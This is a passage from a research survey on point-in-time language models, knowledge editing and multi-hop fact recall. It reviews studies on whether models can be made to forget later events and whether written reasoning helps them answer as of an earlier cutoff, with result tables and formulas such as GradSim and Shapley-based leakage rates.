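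Small models can still show how much later knowledge matters. Yan and colleagues used DatedGPT to rate about 61,000 news headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good or bad for a company's share price. They rated each headline with the model whose training ended the year before it, and again with the 2024 model. A one-standard-deviation rise in the earlier models' ratings was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher, compared with 0.330 for the 2024 model. This comparison comes close to observing both δ_θt(Q) and δ_θ(Q). Some of the difference may reflect general ability, because the later versions also did slightly better on language tests.

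Kelly and colleagues found no such advantage when they chose shares using the vectors that PIT-4B computes from news articles. Portfolios based on the date-limited versions did about as well as those based on the final version, and sometimes better. Later knowledge may affect a model's stated judgement of a headline more than it affects these vectors.

### Errors in the dates

A point-in-time model is free of later facts only if its training text predates them. Yan and colleagues filtered web pages by the date a crawler copied them, not the date they were written. This is safe because a page copied in 2015 can't describe events of 2016, though some pages are much older than their label. Teaching a model to follow instructions is riskier because modern models write many of the usual examples. Yan and colleagues had a modern model write questions and answers from each year's documents, using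 only words from the document and a list of connecting words.

They also measured how predictable company news from different periods was for each model. For the 2020 model, news became steadily harder to predict from around its cutoff, as expected if it had seen nothing later. But a few later documents could still be in its training data without noticeably changing this average. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment, a single report of an outcome was enough to improve a forecast slightly.

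Older text is harder to date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) traces some of its leakage to journals that began before 1913, whose later volumes passed the date filter. It also warns that modern social values could have leaked in without the tests detecting them. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, talkie is a model with 13 billion weights that was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. AI Beat's *talkie 1930 vintage llm* (2026) reports that talkie's makers acknowledge the model has some information about Franklin Roosevelt and the Second World War. Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so his name could have come from text published before 1931, but information about the war must have come from later text.

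A model that has read nothing later than its period may also fail to sound convincingly like that period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language contexts from 1831 to 1930 and found none fully persuasive. Models trained only on historical text were best at assigning high probability to suitable answers, but commercial models were much better at writing answers.

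### Keeping facts in a database

A point-in-time model leaves out everything after a date, while a limited memory language model is meant to make individual facts removable. It learns language in the usual way, but it is trained to look facts up in a database instead of storing them in its weights. Developers can then remove a fact by deleting its entry, without retraining the model.

Raeesi and Roed (July 2026) tested whether facts deleted this way were gone in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*. They used the released 382-million-weight model with its original database and with twelve small ones they built. For each fact, they asked the same question with the full database, with the fact and its aliases deleted, and with the same deletion but no database access. A correct answer in the last case would have to come from the weights.

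Across 12,228 deletions, the model gave the deleted answer without the database only 0.11% of the time. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the weights hold little. The model was trained to look facts up, so it may be poor at expressing what its weights do contain, and the audit scored only written answers.

The model recovered more of the deleted facts when it could use the database. It still gave the deleted answer in 0.7% of cases with the original database and in 13.6% with one that Raeesi and Roed had filled with similar entries. For example, after they deleted Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, the model found an entry that gave the same city as the seat of the country's government. The 13.6% understates the recovery, because the model answered only about 33% of these questions correctly before the deletion and so kept about two fifths of its original accuracy.

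Supporting facts are a problem here too, though a developer can search for them more easily in a database than in a model's weights. Raeesi and Roed suggest also deleting entries that closely resemble the target. That would remove the entry about the seat of government, but not necessarily two facts that don't resemble the target and together imply the answer. Their audit didn't include multi-hop questions.

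## Are consequences stored, or worked out when asked?

A model may store the year of the Tokyo Games as a separate fact, or work it out from the pandemic whenever someone asks. Forgetting the pandemic should change the model's answer only if it works the year out.

*Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a model can name the continent that will host the next Olympic Games. It can go through the host country, from the Games to Japan and from Japan to Asia. It can also use a shortcut, a direct link between "the next Games" and "Asia" that it learned from text mentioning both. If an edit changes the host country to France, the first route gives Europe, but the shortcut still gives Asia.

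An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, because the model could also answer Asia by working out the continent from an old copy of the host country that the edit missed. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how a model combines two facts.

### Two facts in one pass

A model that writes out its steps can write "Japan" and then read it back, but otherwise it has to retrieve both facts in a single pass through its layers. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied the single-pass case with 82,020 prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The answer is Yoko Ono, and John Lennon is the bridge entity, the unnamed link between the two facts. They removed prompts that a model could complete without the word "Imagine" or without "performer", because a model that could do so was probably using a shortcut. For each of six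 models, they then compared prompts it completed correctly with prompts it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately.

To read the hidden states, they used Patchscopes, a method that copies a state into a second prompt, which leads the model to describe whatever the state represents. When a model answered correctly, they typically found this sequence:

1. In the early layers, the state at the end of "Imagine" comes to represent John Lennon. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, this first happened around layer 8 on average.
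2. In the middle layers, information about Lennon moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, the state at the last token comes to represent Yoko Ono, around layer 17 on average in the same model.

The second fact must therefore come from the later layers, which may not hold it. To test this, Biran and colleagues took a state from a later layer and put it into an earlier one during a second run, which gave the model more layers in which to find the second fact. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers. They counted an answer as corrected if any of hundreds of pairs of layers produced the right answer, so these figures are an upper limit on what the method could achieve.

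The steps may not always happen in this order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions that require three facts. In Llama 3, the final answer first became readable at the last token around layer 5 on average, but the two bridge entities only became readable there around layers 15 and 18. If the model had retrieved one fact after another, the bridge entities should have appeared before the answer, so it may have recalled some of these answers directly.

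### Why an edit can miss the second use

The same fact can come first or second in a chain. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* gives the example of an edit that moves Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford. A question about the mayor of Spain's capital uses the edited fact first. The question names Spain, so the model can look up the capital in its early layers. A question about the capital of the country where Barcelona is located uses the edited fact second. The model must first identify Spain, so it looks up the capital in deeper layers, where the answer is still Madrid.

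The researchers edited GPT-J with PMET, a method that, like MEMIT, changes the early layers. The model answered 64.3% of questions correctly when the edited fact came first and 2.9% when it came second. Before editing, it had answered 50.6% and 41.7% of these questions correctly, respectively. Adding a second edit in the deeper layers, based on two-step prompts, raised overall accuracy on a set of multi-hop questions from 15.9% to 28.4%. Accuracy was only 15.1% when they used the same prompts to edit the early layers, so the location of the edit mattered. But the prompts came from the same collection of facts as the test questions, which may have made the improvement larger.

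Fine-tuning has the opposite weakness. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on invented changes to facts. The models answered 81% to 89% of questions correctly when the edited fact was the last step in the reasoning, but only about 30% when it was the first. A model might correctly state that a woman was now a citizen of Japan, then name the head of state of her old country. In 25% to 56% of the errors, the model gave the new intermediate answer, such as "Japan", as its final answer.

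According to Shi, fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the word "Japan" near its last layers, but the second step reads the country from the middle layers onward. The state in those layers hardly changed. At layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, it was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before fine-tuning and in only 38% after.

Shi then replaced that state with the original model's state when reading "This is about Japan". On fill-in questions, this raised the fine-tuned Qwen model's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 54%. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. If the model could only recall the head of state as a separate fact about the woman, changing the country partway through shouldn't have produced the right new name. So the model can work out many of these answers when asked, and it may give an old answer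 because it started from the old country.

The same diagnosis suggested a remedy, LEGIBLE, which adds a term to the training objective:

L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖².

Here h is the edited model's state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and e is the original model's state when it reads "Japan". Minimising the term makes h similar to e, so the later layers process the phrase much as they would "Japan". Qwen's accuracy on questions where the edited fact came first rose from 30% to 71%. The unedited model scored 54% on the same chains with its own facts.

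### Facts learned in separate documents

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024; first published as *The Two-Hop Curse*) used invented facts, so the models could not have already learned shortcuts between them. The researchers made up 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 chains, the training data also included the combined question, with and without written steps, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts, in 30 wordings each, and the researchers tested them on combined questions such as where Russ's spouse was born.

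Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, all four were at chance level. Storing the second fact in earlier layers than the first doesn't seem to fully explain this, because about half of the pairs should have been in the right order by luck. Forcing the right order in Llama, by training layers 0–12 on the first facts and layers 12–24 on the second, didn't improve accuracy either.

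Llama did better when both facts appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues suggest that "Russ" then directly predicts "Showing", which would be a stored consequence. Llama also did better when only the first fact was invented. After learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes answer questions about Scala's creator or release year. Across 17 such sets of facts, it knew over 99% of the first facts and about 65% of the second, and answered about 20% of the combined questions. If it had always combined the facts it knew, it would have answered roughly 64%. No text had linked these people to the answers, so shortcuts can't explain the result.

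Balesni and colleagues couldn't explain why one natural fact made such a difference. They suspected that a model learns "Hay" as an output when it is trained on Russ's marriage, but has to use it as an input to look up the birthplace, and that the two representations don't match. Shi later found something similar.

### Learning to combine facts after long training

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tracked a model's change from storing consequences to working them out in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 facts about an invented world, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. The training data contained all the facts and some of the conclusions that follow from pairs of them. They set aside 5% of the facts, which appeared in the training data but were not used in any of its conclusions.

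After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned over 99% of its training data but correctly answered at most 9.2% of new combined questions. With about 50 times more training, its accuracy on new combinations of the ordinary facts became nearly perfect, a delayed improvement called grokking. Its accuracy on combinations of the set-aside facts stayed at zero, even after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues attribute the delay to competition between two ways of fitting the data. The model can memorise every conclusion, or it can store the facts in its lower layers and a second copy in its upper layers, for use as the second step. With A facts in total, A′ facts that appear in combinations, and φ training conclusions for each of those, the two ways require it to store

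N_memorise = A + φA′ and N_combine ≤ 2A.

In this experiment φ was 7.2, so memorising requires storing about 314,000 items, while combining requires at most 80,000. Memorising is quicker to learn, but training gradually favours the solution that stores less.

The second copy also explains the failure with the set-aside facts. The model never needed them as a second step during training, so nothing in training pushed it to store them in the upper layers. An editor that changes a fact in only one place would leave the other copy intact. When the model compared two entities, such as two people to see which was older, it looked up both ages in parallel in the lower layers and handled set-aside facts correctly.

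This may explain Balesni and colleagues' result with Scala, since ordinary training could already have put facts about Scala in the upper layers. But placement can't be the whole explanation, because putting invented facts in the right layers didn't help. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that lower layers can represent the bridge entity correctly while upper layers have learned only to output it. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) overcame a similar failure in small models by adding training examples that map each bridge entity to itself.

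### How many steps newer models manage

The older results suggested that models could barely combine facts without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested this with facts that models already knew but had probably not seen combined. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. A model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%.

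| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four facts, every model was at or near chance. The Claude and Gemini scores come from prompts with a count from 1 to 300 after the question. Without the count, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. The extra text gives a model more positions to compute at but no more layers, so a lack of layers can't be the only limit. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt rejected any response that showed reasoning, but there is a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned without showing it.

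Retrieving the facts seems to be harder than chaining them. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-step question correctly and over 75% of those with four steps. Accuracy also depended on how familiar the facts were. Claude Opus 4's score on two-fact questions rose from 31% to 52% on a set Greenblatt chose because the facts were better known.

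Smaller models still have trouble. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of several designs with up to 8 billion weights on up to a trillion tokens, then asked for birth years that depended on an unnamed second person. Most models scored close to random guessing. Only the 8-billion-weight transformers reached about 50%, and they lost most of their advantage when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text.

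Greenblatt's results show that language models can combine separately learned facts without writing out the steps, and models released since January 2026 may do even better. But these results don't overturn the findings on newly taught facts. Shi's three models could combine about half of the facts they already knew but only 30% of those added by ordinary fine-tuning. All three were small, so it remains uncertain how a leading model would handle an edited fact.

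### Shared weights as a sign that an edit will spread

If a model works out a consequence from its cause, the two answers should depend on some of the same weights. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, measured this overlap with gradients, which show how changing each weight would affect the probability of an answer. For an edited fact with question qₓ and answer aₓ, and a related fact with question q_y and answer a_y, the measure is

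GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y)).

It is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. To see why it might predict whether an edit spreads, suppose training changes the weights by η times the first gradient, where η is a small number. The probability of the second answer then changes by approximately

η · ‖∇P(aₓ | qₓ)‖ · ‖∇P(a_y | q_y)‖ · GradSim(x, y).

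When the similarity is zero, a small step of this kind doesn't change the related answer, however closely the two facts are logically connected.

Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with ROME and MEMIT and tested the edited models on RippleEdits. The correlation between GradSim and success on related questions reached 0.85. This may partly reflect whether the edit itself worked, because the results fell into two clusters, which the researchers think were successful and unsuccessful edits. They found no significant correlation on questions whose answers should have stayed the same.

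They also examined three kinds of failure, using an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria:

- **Negation.** The edited model completes "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the statement and its negation are very similar, so the edit raises the probability of "Syria" in both.
- **Spreading too far.** Asked what language DiCaprio speaks, the model may answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". The wrong answer has the higher gradient similarity to the edited fact.
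- **Other languages.** In Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, an edit in one language hardly affected answers in the other. Most similarities were close to zero.

The paper's abstract links these failures to very low similarity, but the negation failures occur when similarity is high. GradSim appears to measure how much two answers overlap in the weights, not whether one follows from the other. A high value therefore doesn't show that a model derives one answer from the other, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they found only a correlation.

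### Old answers that survive an edit

Ju and colleagues looked for stored consequences more directly. For each of 3,000 chains in MQuAKE-CF, they counted how often the first and last items appeared in the same Wikipedia paragraph. More than two thirds of the pairs appeared together at least once. Fanta and Atlanta, where the drink's manufacturer, the Coca-Cola Company, has its headquarters, appeared together 25,834 times, so a model has many chances to learn to link them directly rather than through the company.

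They then edited GPT-J and Llama 2 7B and asked each multi-hop question in three wordings. In 15% to 24% of cases, depending on the model and editor, the model gave every edited fact correctly but still gave the old final answer to at least one wording. The cases where it gave the old answer to all three wordings tended to involve pairs that appeared together more often.

Next they took the pairs that had appeared together more than ten times, found the feed-forward units that contributed most to the multi-hop answer, and set them to zero. The share of cases with an old answer fell from 29–32% to 21–25% in Llama 2, and by less than four percentage points in GPT-J. The share with a correct new answer rose by less than three points at best and fell slightly in one setting, so removing the old answer seldom led the model to the new one.

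Ju and colleagues attribute all the surviving old answers to shortcuts. Some could instead come from an old copy of the edited fact in deeper layers that ROME and MEMIT don't edit. The link between surviving answers and how often two names appear together favours the shortcut explanation, although well-known facts may also have stronger copies.

A model can also both store an answer and work it out. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, first represented Texas and then Austin. According to Balesni and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers found shortcuts alongside such two-step circuits. Changing "Texas" might therefore weaken the answer "Austin" without removing it.

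### Widely reported and obscure effects of the pandemic

These experiments all used chains of facts or simple comparisons, so applying their results to causes and effects takes some extrapolation. Many articles mention the Tokyo Games and 2021 together, and many of these, such as lists of medal winners, don't mention the pandemic. A model trained on them probably stores the year directly instead of working it out from the pandemic, in which case an edit that removes the pandemic would leave the year unchanged.

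A village flower show planned for July 2020 is different if no text in the training data reports what happened to it. A model can then only infer that the organisers probably cancelled it, so making the model forget the pandemic should change its answer. But the model may also have learned from thousands of other cancellations that events planned for mid-2020 didn't take place, and it could retain that pattern after forgetting the reason for it.

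This would also affect how we interpret tests of simulated cutoffs. The Counterfactual questions in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* came from Wikipedia articles, so many of the effects they cover are well documented. A cutoff instruction may therefore have to suppress a stored effect as well as its cause.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by controlling how often the training text states an effect. Researchers would invent a set of causes and a rule connecting them to their effects, then train copies of a model on text in which 0, 1, 16 or 256 documents state each effect directly. They would edit each model to change the causes, confirm that it gives the new causes when asked, and then ask about the effects. They would also need Shi's test, which replaces the model's internal representation of the cause while it answers, to detect old versions of the cause that the edit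 missed.

| Where the old effect comes from | After editing the cause | After replacing the cause's internal representation |
|---|---|---|
| A separately stored fact | Stays | Stays |
| The cause, with every copy changed | Changes | Changes |
| The cause, from a copy the edit missed | Stays | Changes |

If models store the effects that they read about often, the share in the first row should rise with the number of documents.

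Researchers have run parts of this experiment on chains of facts. Ju and colleagues related surviving answers to how often two names appear together in natural text, but that frequency also reflects how famous the names are. Shi replaced the bridge entity, but only in chains where the second fact is fixed, such as who leads a country. Hase and colleagues invented a world where a person's school affects their likely occupation, which is closer to an uncertain causal link. Researchers could run the full experiment in this world by varying how many sentences state each person's occupation and replacing the school's representation while the model answers.

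## Does written reasoning help a model ignore later events, or bring them back?

One hypothesis is that written reasoning helps a model ignore later events because it gives the model room to work out what people expected at the cutoff. For example, a model prompted to answer as if it were 2018 might count four years on from the 2016 Games and date the Tokyo Games to 2020. The other hypothesis is that written reasoning hurts, because writing about a subject brings back related information, including the events the model is supposed to ignore. The same model might write that the pandemic delayed the Games, and then answer 2021.

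Earlier results are mixed. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, did far better on causal questions than DeepSeek-V3. But Li and colleagues found that asking for written reasoning hardly changed how well forecasts under a cutoff matched forecasts made in true ignorance of later events.

### Reasoning as a way of remembering

Research on ordinary factual questions supports the second hypothesis. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models with reasoning switched on and off, using two sets of mostly simple questions that need no intermediate steps. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and checked whether any was correct. Reasoning raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

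To find out why, the researchers replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This raised the accuracy of single answers from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one question set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other, so some of the benefit comes from extra computation alone. Real reasoning raised accuracy further. The researchers then collected the facts mentioned in the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain, apparently because recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall, an effect they call factual priming. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) also considers whether reasoning helps by deriving answers from other facts or by producing more varied guesses, and concludes that it mainly helps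 a model recall facts it already holds.

Neither study used a cutoff. With a cutoff, factual priming could work in either direction, depending on which facts the model writes first. 2021 should be easier to recall after the model writes about the sports cancelled in 2020, and 2020 should be easier after it writes about the Olympic cycle.

### Two short prompts that beat "think step by step"

Asai and colleagues varied what a model writes before it answers. All their prompts begin with P1, the cutoff instruction from *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, and four of them add one of these requests:

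- **Step by step:** reason through the question, starting from "Let's think step by step".
- **Plan and solve:** write a plan of two to five steps, then carry it out.
- **Self-Recall:** write one short sentence stating the cutoff and the restriction.
- **Question-Recall:** write one short sentence about relevant events with their years, or state that there were none before the cutoff.

Two more prompts combine the recall requests in either order. The table shows the results on the Counterfactual questions. Each cell lists the hard score, which counts only the expected earlier answer, and then the soft score, which counts any answer except the later one.

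| Added to P1 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.505 / 0.567 | 0.390 / 0.514 | 0.616 / 0.683 |
| Step by step | 0.251 / 0.286 | 0.326 / 0.416 | 0.612 / 0.674 |
| Plan and solve | 0.317 / 0.360 | 0.364 / 0.454 | 0.564 / 0.626 |
| Self-Recall | 0.646 / 0.772 | 0.532 / 0.655 | 0.684 / 0.776 |
| Question-Recall | 0.551 / 0.594 | 0.436 / 0.529 | 0.689 / 0.770 |
| Self-Recall, then Question-Recall | 0.664 / 0.740 | 0.586 / 0.651 | 0.702 / 0.819 |
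| Question-Recall, then Self-Recall | 0.597 / 0.678 | 0.502 / 0.588 | 0.712 / 0.824 |

Thinking step by step halved GPT-4o's hard score. The soft scores show that it also made the model give the later answer more often, to 71% of the questions instead of 43%, so the drop wasn't just due to other mistakes.

The prompts also did little to improve derivation. When GPT-4o avoided the later answer, it chose the expected one 84% to 93% of the time, whatever the prompt. But this format hardly tests derivation, because the instructions for writing the questions called for two options that are clearly wrong with or without the disruption. A model that rules out the later answer therefore has only one plausible option left.

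One question, with a cutoff of 2005, is when the YouTube Partner Program launched, and the expected answer is "Never launched". Thinking step by step, the model wrote that YouTube was founded in 2005 and launched the programme in 2007, and it answered 2007. With plan and solve, it wrote a plan to use "pre-2005 knowledge" but still produced 2007. With Self-Recall, it wrote that its knowledge ended in December 2004 and gave the expected answer. Nobody in 2004 could have worked out anything about YouTube, so this question tests only whether a model leaves out the later fact.

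Asai and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning encourages models to retrieve later facts. The example is consistent with this, but they didn't count how often such facts appeared in the reasoning. Question-Recall can also lead models to retrieve later facts. When asked to define "flash mob" with a cutoff of 2003, the model recalled that the first widely recognised one took place in 2003, then gave the modern definition. This may be why two of the three models did better when they stated the cutoff before recalling any facts.

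It is less clear why Self-Recall works. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* found that models leak less when the cutoff comes before the question than when it comes after, and less with an explicit rule than with a phrase such as "Assume today is". It argues that prompts set a general context but don't make the model check the date of each fact. The Self-Recall sentence comes after the question, so its position can't explain the benefit. The benefit may come from the model writing the rule itself or from repetition, but Asai and colleagues didn't compare Self-Recall with a prompt that stated the cutoff twice.

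### When the question names the event

Written reasoning often helped on direct questions. On the Factual set, it raised GPT-4o's score from 0.647 to 0.710 and Llama's from 0.681 to 0.708, although gpt-oss-120b's fell slightly. It also helped in Asai and colleagues' test of whether Llama would deny 900 historical events from after the cutoff.

| Added to P1 | Cutoff in the event's year | Nine years before | Average of ten cutoffs |
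|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.673 | 0.749 | 0.720 |
| Step by step | 0.858 | 0.824 | 0.822 |
| Self-Recall | 0.794 | 0.833 | 0.816 |
| Question-Recall | 0.827 | 0.806 | 0.782 |
| Self-Recall, then Question-Recall | 0.910 | 0.892 | 0.895 |

One of the Factual questions suggests how a later fact can help. With a cutoff of 2021, the model had to say whether Bitcoin is legal tender in El Salvador. In its written steps, it gave the date of the parliamentary vote, 9 June 2021, noted that its knowledge ended in December 2020, and concluded that the answer was no. The model had retrieved what the prompt told it to ignore, but used the date to rule it out. In the YouTube example, it also wrote down a date after the cutoff, but never compared that date with the cutoff. A direct question names the event whose date the model has to check. A causal question leaves out the disruption, so the model would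 first have to identify it.

All 900 questions are direct, so the rise from 0.720 to 0.895 isn't evidence that the recall prompts help with consequences. The right answer is also "no" under every cutoff, so a model that became more likely to say "no" would score well. Asai and colleagues don't report whether Llama still answered "yes" about events from before the cutoff.

### Why GPT-4o's baseline was so much higher in 2026

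GPT-4o's soft score of 0.567 with P1 alone is far above the 0.144 that it scored with the same instruction in 2025, or the 0.201 with P2. Part of the rise may come from Asai and colleagues' filter, which removed questions that any of their models got wrong without a cutoff. A rough calculation shows how much the filter could explain. Suppose GPT-4o gave the later answer without a cutoff to a share q of the 2025 questions. Let s be the chance that the cutoff then made it drop that answer, and r the chance that it switched to the later answer on the remaining questions. Its success rate in 2025 was then

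q·s + (1 − q)·r.

The filter sets q to 1 and leaves s unchanged. If s was also 0.567 in 2025 and r was zero, a success rate of 0.144 would require q to be about 0.25, or about 0.29 using the hard score of 0.505 for s. In either case, GPT-4o would have missed the later answer to more than 70% of the questions, even though it had written them from Wikipedia articles. That seems unlikely, so the filter probably explains only part of the rise.

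The two restored answer options account for at most about 6 points of the soft score. Asai and colleagues also asked for the "most reasonable" answer, which may encourage a model to infer an answer.

GPT-4o's Factual score moved the other way, from 0.855 to 0.647, so something else must differ between the studies. The filter could have caused this fall by keeping the best-known facts, which should be the hardest to suppress, but then the Counterfactual score should have fallen too. OpenAI has also released several versions of GPT-4o, and the studies may have tested different ones. Comparisons between prompts within one study avoid these problems, but we can't conclude much from comparing GPT-4o's 0.251 with the 0.72 that DeepSeek-R1 scored in 2025.

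### Prompted steps and trained reasoning

R1 and V3 answered the same questions under the same rules, so training may explain the difference between them. Developers train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, and such models learn to check and revise what they have written. GPT-4o's prompted steps are short, and in examples like the YouTube one, the first fact it writes determines the answer. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) similarly found that on questions about the effects of policies, the first step tended to follow the intuitive answer, and later steps only partly overcame it. In one famous experiment, a daycare centre fined parents for collecting their children late, and surprisingly, more parents came late. Models were right about this experiment only 39% of the time.

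The results for gpt-oss-120b fit this explanation. OpenAI trained it to reason before answering, so asking for visible steps should add little, and its hard score barely changed. On forecasts, Li and colleagues found larger gaps for reasoning models, but they counted gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss model as non-reasoning models.

R1's high score could also have causes other than better derivation. Extra computation might be enough to explain it, and was part of the explanation for Gemini. To check, researchers could adapt Gekhman and colleagues' method to Asai and colleagues' filtered questions, replacing R1's reasoning with filler of the same length in one test and deleting only the sentences about later events in another. If R1 uses its reasoning to derive the earlier answer, filler should lower its score. If the reasoning also brings back later events, deleting those sentences should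 raise the score.

### Reasoning from a false premise

A model answering as of 2018 has to ignore what it knows about 2021 but still use what it knows about the Olympic cycle. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, studied this combination. To answer "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?", a model has to ignore where Paris is but remember where the tower is. They gave models a premise and asked a yes-or-no question about causes, so guessing would score 50%.

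| Premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with stored knowledge | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90% to 100% |
| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75% |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | About 50% |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain cause flooding? | High |

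Asking GPT-4o to think step by step didn't solve the problem, and GPT-5, which reasons before answering, also scored near chance when the premise contradicted what it knew. This counts against the first hypothesis, because the models could work through the consequence before answering and still failed. But some of the expected answers are debatable. A model could accept that rain makes deserts expand and still doubt that cacti would benefit from the rain. A cutoff is also less strange than these premises, since the model has to return to something people once believed.

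Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised accuracy to about 90% when the premise added something new, but hardly helped when it contradicted stored knowledge. To see what models learn from fine-tuning, Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers on an invented world until they could combine pairs of facts, then fine-tuned them on questions with a false premise. The models quickly learned to repeat the name in the premise. If the question were which country the Eiffel Tower is in, this would give the right answer when the premise implies "Italy", but it would also give "Canada" when the premise only moves New York to Canada. The models never did well on irrelevant premises like this one, although these made up a third of the training examples.

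The same models easily learned to write out their steps when no premise contradicted their knowledge, so general forgetting wasn't the cause. They also did well on all three kinds of question when the researchers mixed such questions into the original training. The models could override a fact, but fine-tuning didn't teach them when to do it.

Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, made the task easier by putting every premise in the prompt, so the model needed no stored facts. They told 11 models to judge only whether a conclusion followed from the premises, and to write out their steps. Across six datasets, when the conclusion did follow, the models were right 72% of the time if it was true in the real world and 58% if it was false. Negation widened this gap, to more than 30 points for arguments of the form "A or B, not A, so B", but longer chains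 of premises did not.

On short arguments, the models trained to reason were less affected by whether the conclusion was true. On two-premise syllogisms, GPT-4o scored 97.4% for true conclusions and 76.1% for false ones, while o3-mini scored 89.7% for both. But on longer stories, o3-mini scored 90.9% for true conclusions and 76.1% for false ones. This second comparison is rougher because the researchers had the models themselves judge which conclusions were true.

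Joishy and colleagues reduced the average gap from 14 points to 7 with a method called Flag & Reason. They first ask the model whether the conclusion is factually correct, then ask in a second message whether it follows from the premises. The benefit disappeared when both questions were in one message. The method makes the model state the fact it should leave out of its reasoning, much as the model in the El Salvador example stated a fact before ruling it out.

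They also examined which sentences in the reasoning had the most influence by regenerating the text without a given sentence and checking whether later sentences still appeared. In ordinary reasoning, sentences that recalled facts were among the most influential. With Flag & Reason, sentences that planned or carried out the deduction mattered more. A model can therefore recall a fact without spoiling the answer, provided it keeps the fact apart from the premises. A similar prompt for a cutoff would first ask when the relevant events happened, then ask for the 2018 answer.

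### Checking the reasoning claim by claim

If written reasoning brings back later events, some of them appear in the text, where a program can look for them. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* does this for forecasts. Its program splits a model's explanation into single claims, searches for when each became public, and marks the claim ℓ = 1 if that was after the cutoff and ℓ = 0 if not. It then estimates how much each claim contributed to the forecast by rerunning the model with different subsets of the claims.

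The measure of influence is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. If v(S) is how far the claims in a set S move the forecast from its baseline, the value of claim i among n claims is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i. This is the average change when claim i joins the others, over all the orders in which they could arrive. The leakage rate is the share of total influence that comes from later claims:

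Σ|φᵢ|ℓᵢ / Σ|φᵢ|.

Suppose a model with a 2018 cutoff predicts that the Tokyo Games won't open in 2020, and gives two reasons: the summer heat, already a known concern in 2018, and a pandemic. If the heat alone moves the forecast by 0.1, the pandemic alone by 0.6 and both together by 0.8, the heat's value is the average of 0.1 and 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.15. The pandemic's value is the average of 0.6 and 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.65. The leakage rate is the pandemic's share of the total, 0.65/0.80 or about 81%, although only one of the two claims comes from after the cutoff. An exact calculation for n claims requires 2ⁿ subsets, so the program uses a sample of them for explanations with 10 or 20 claims.

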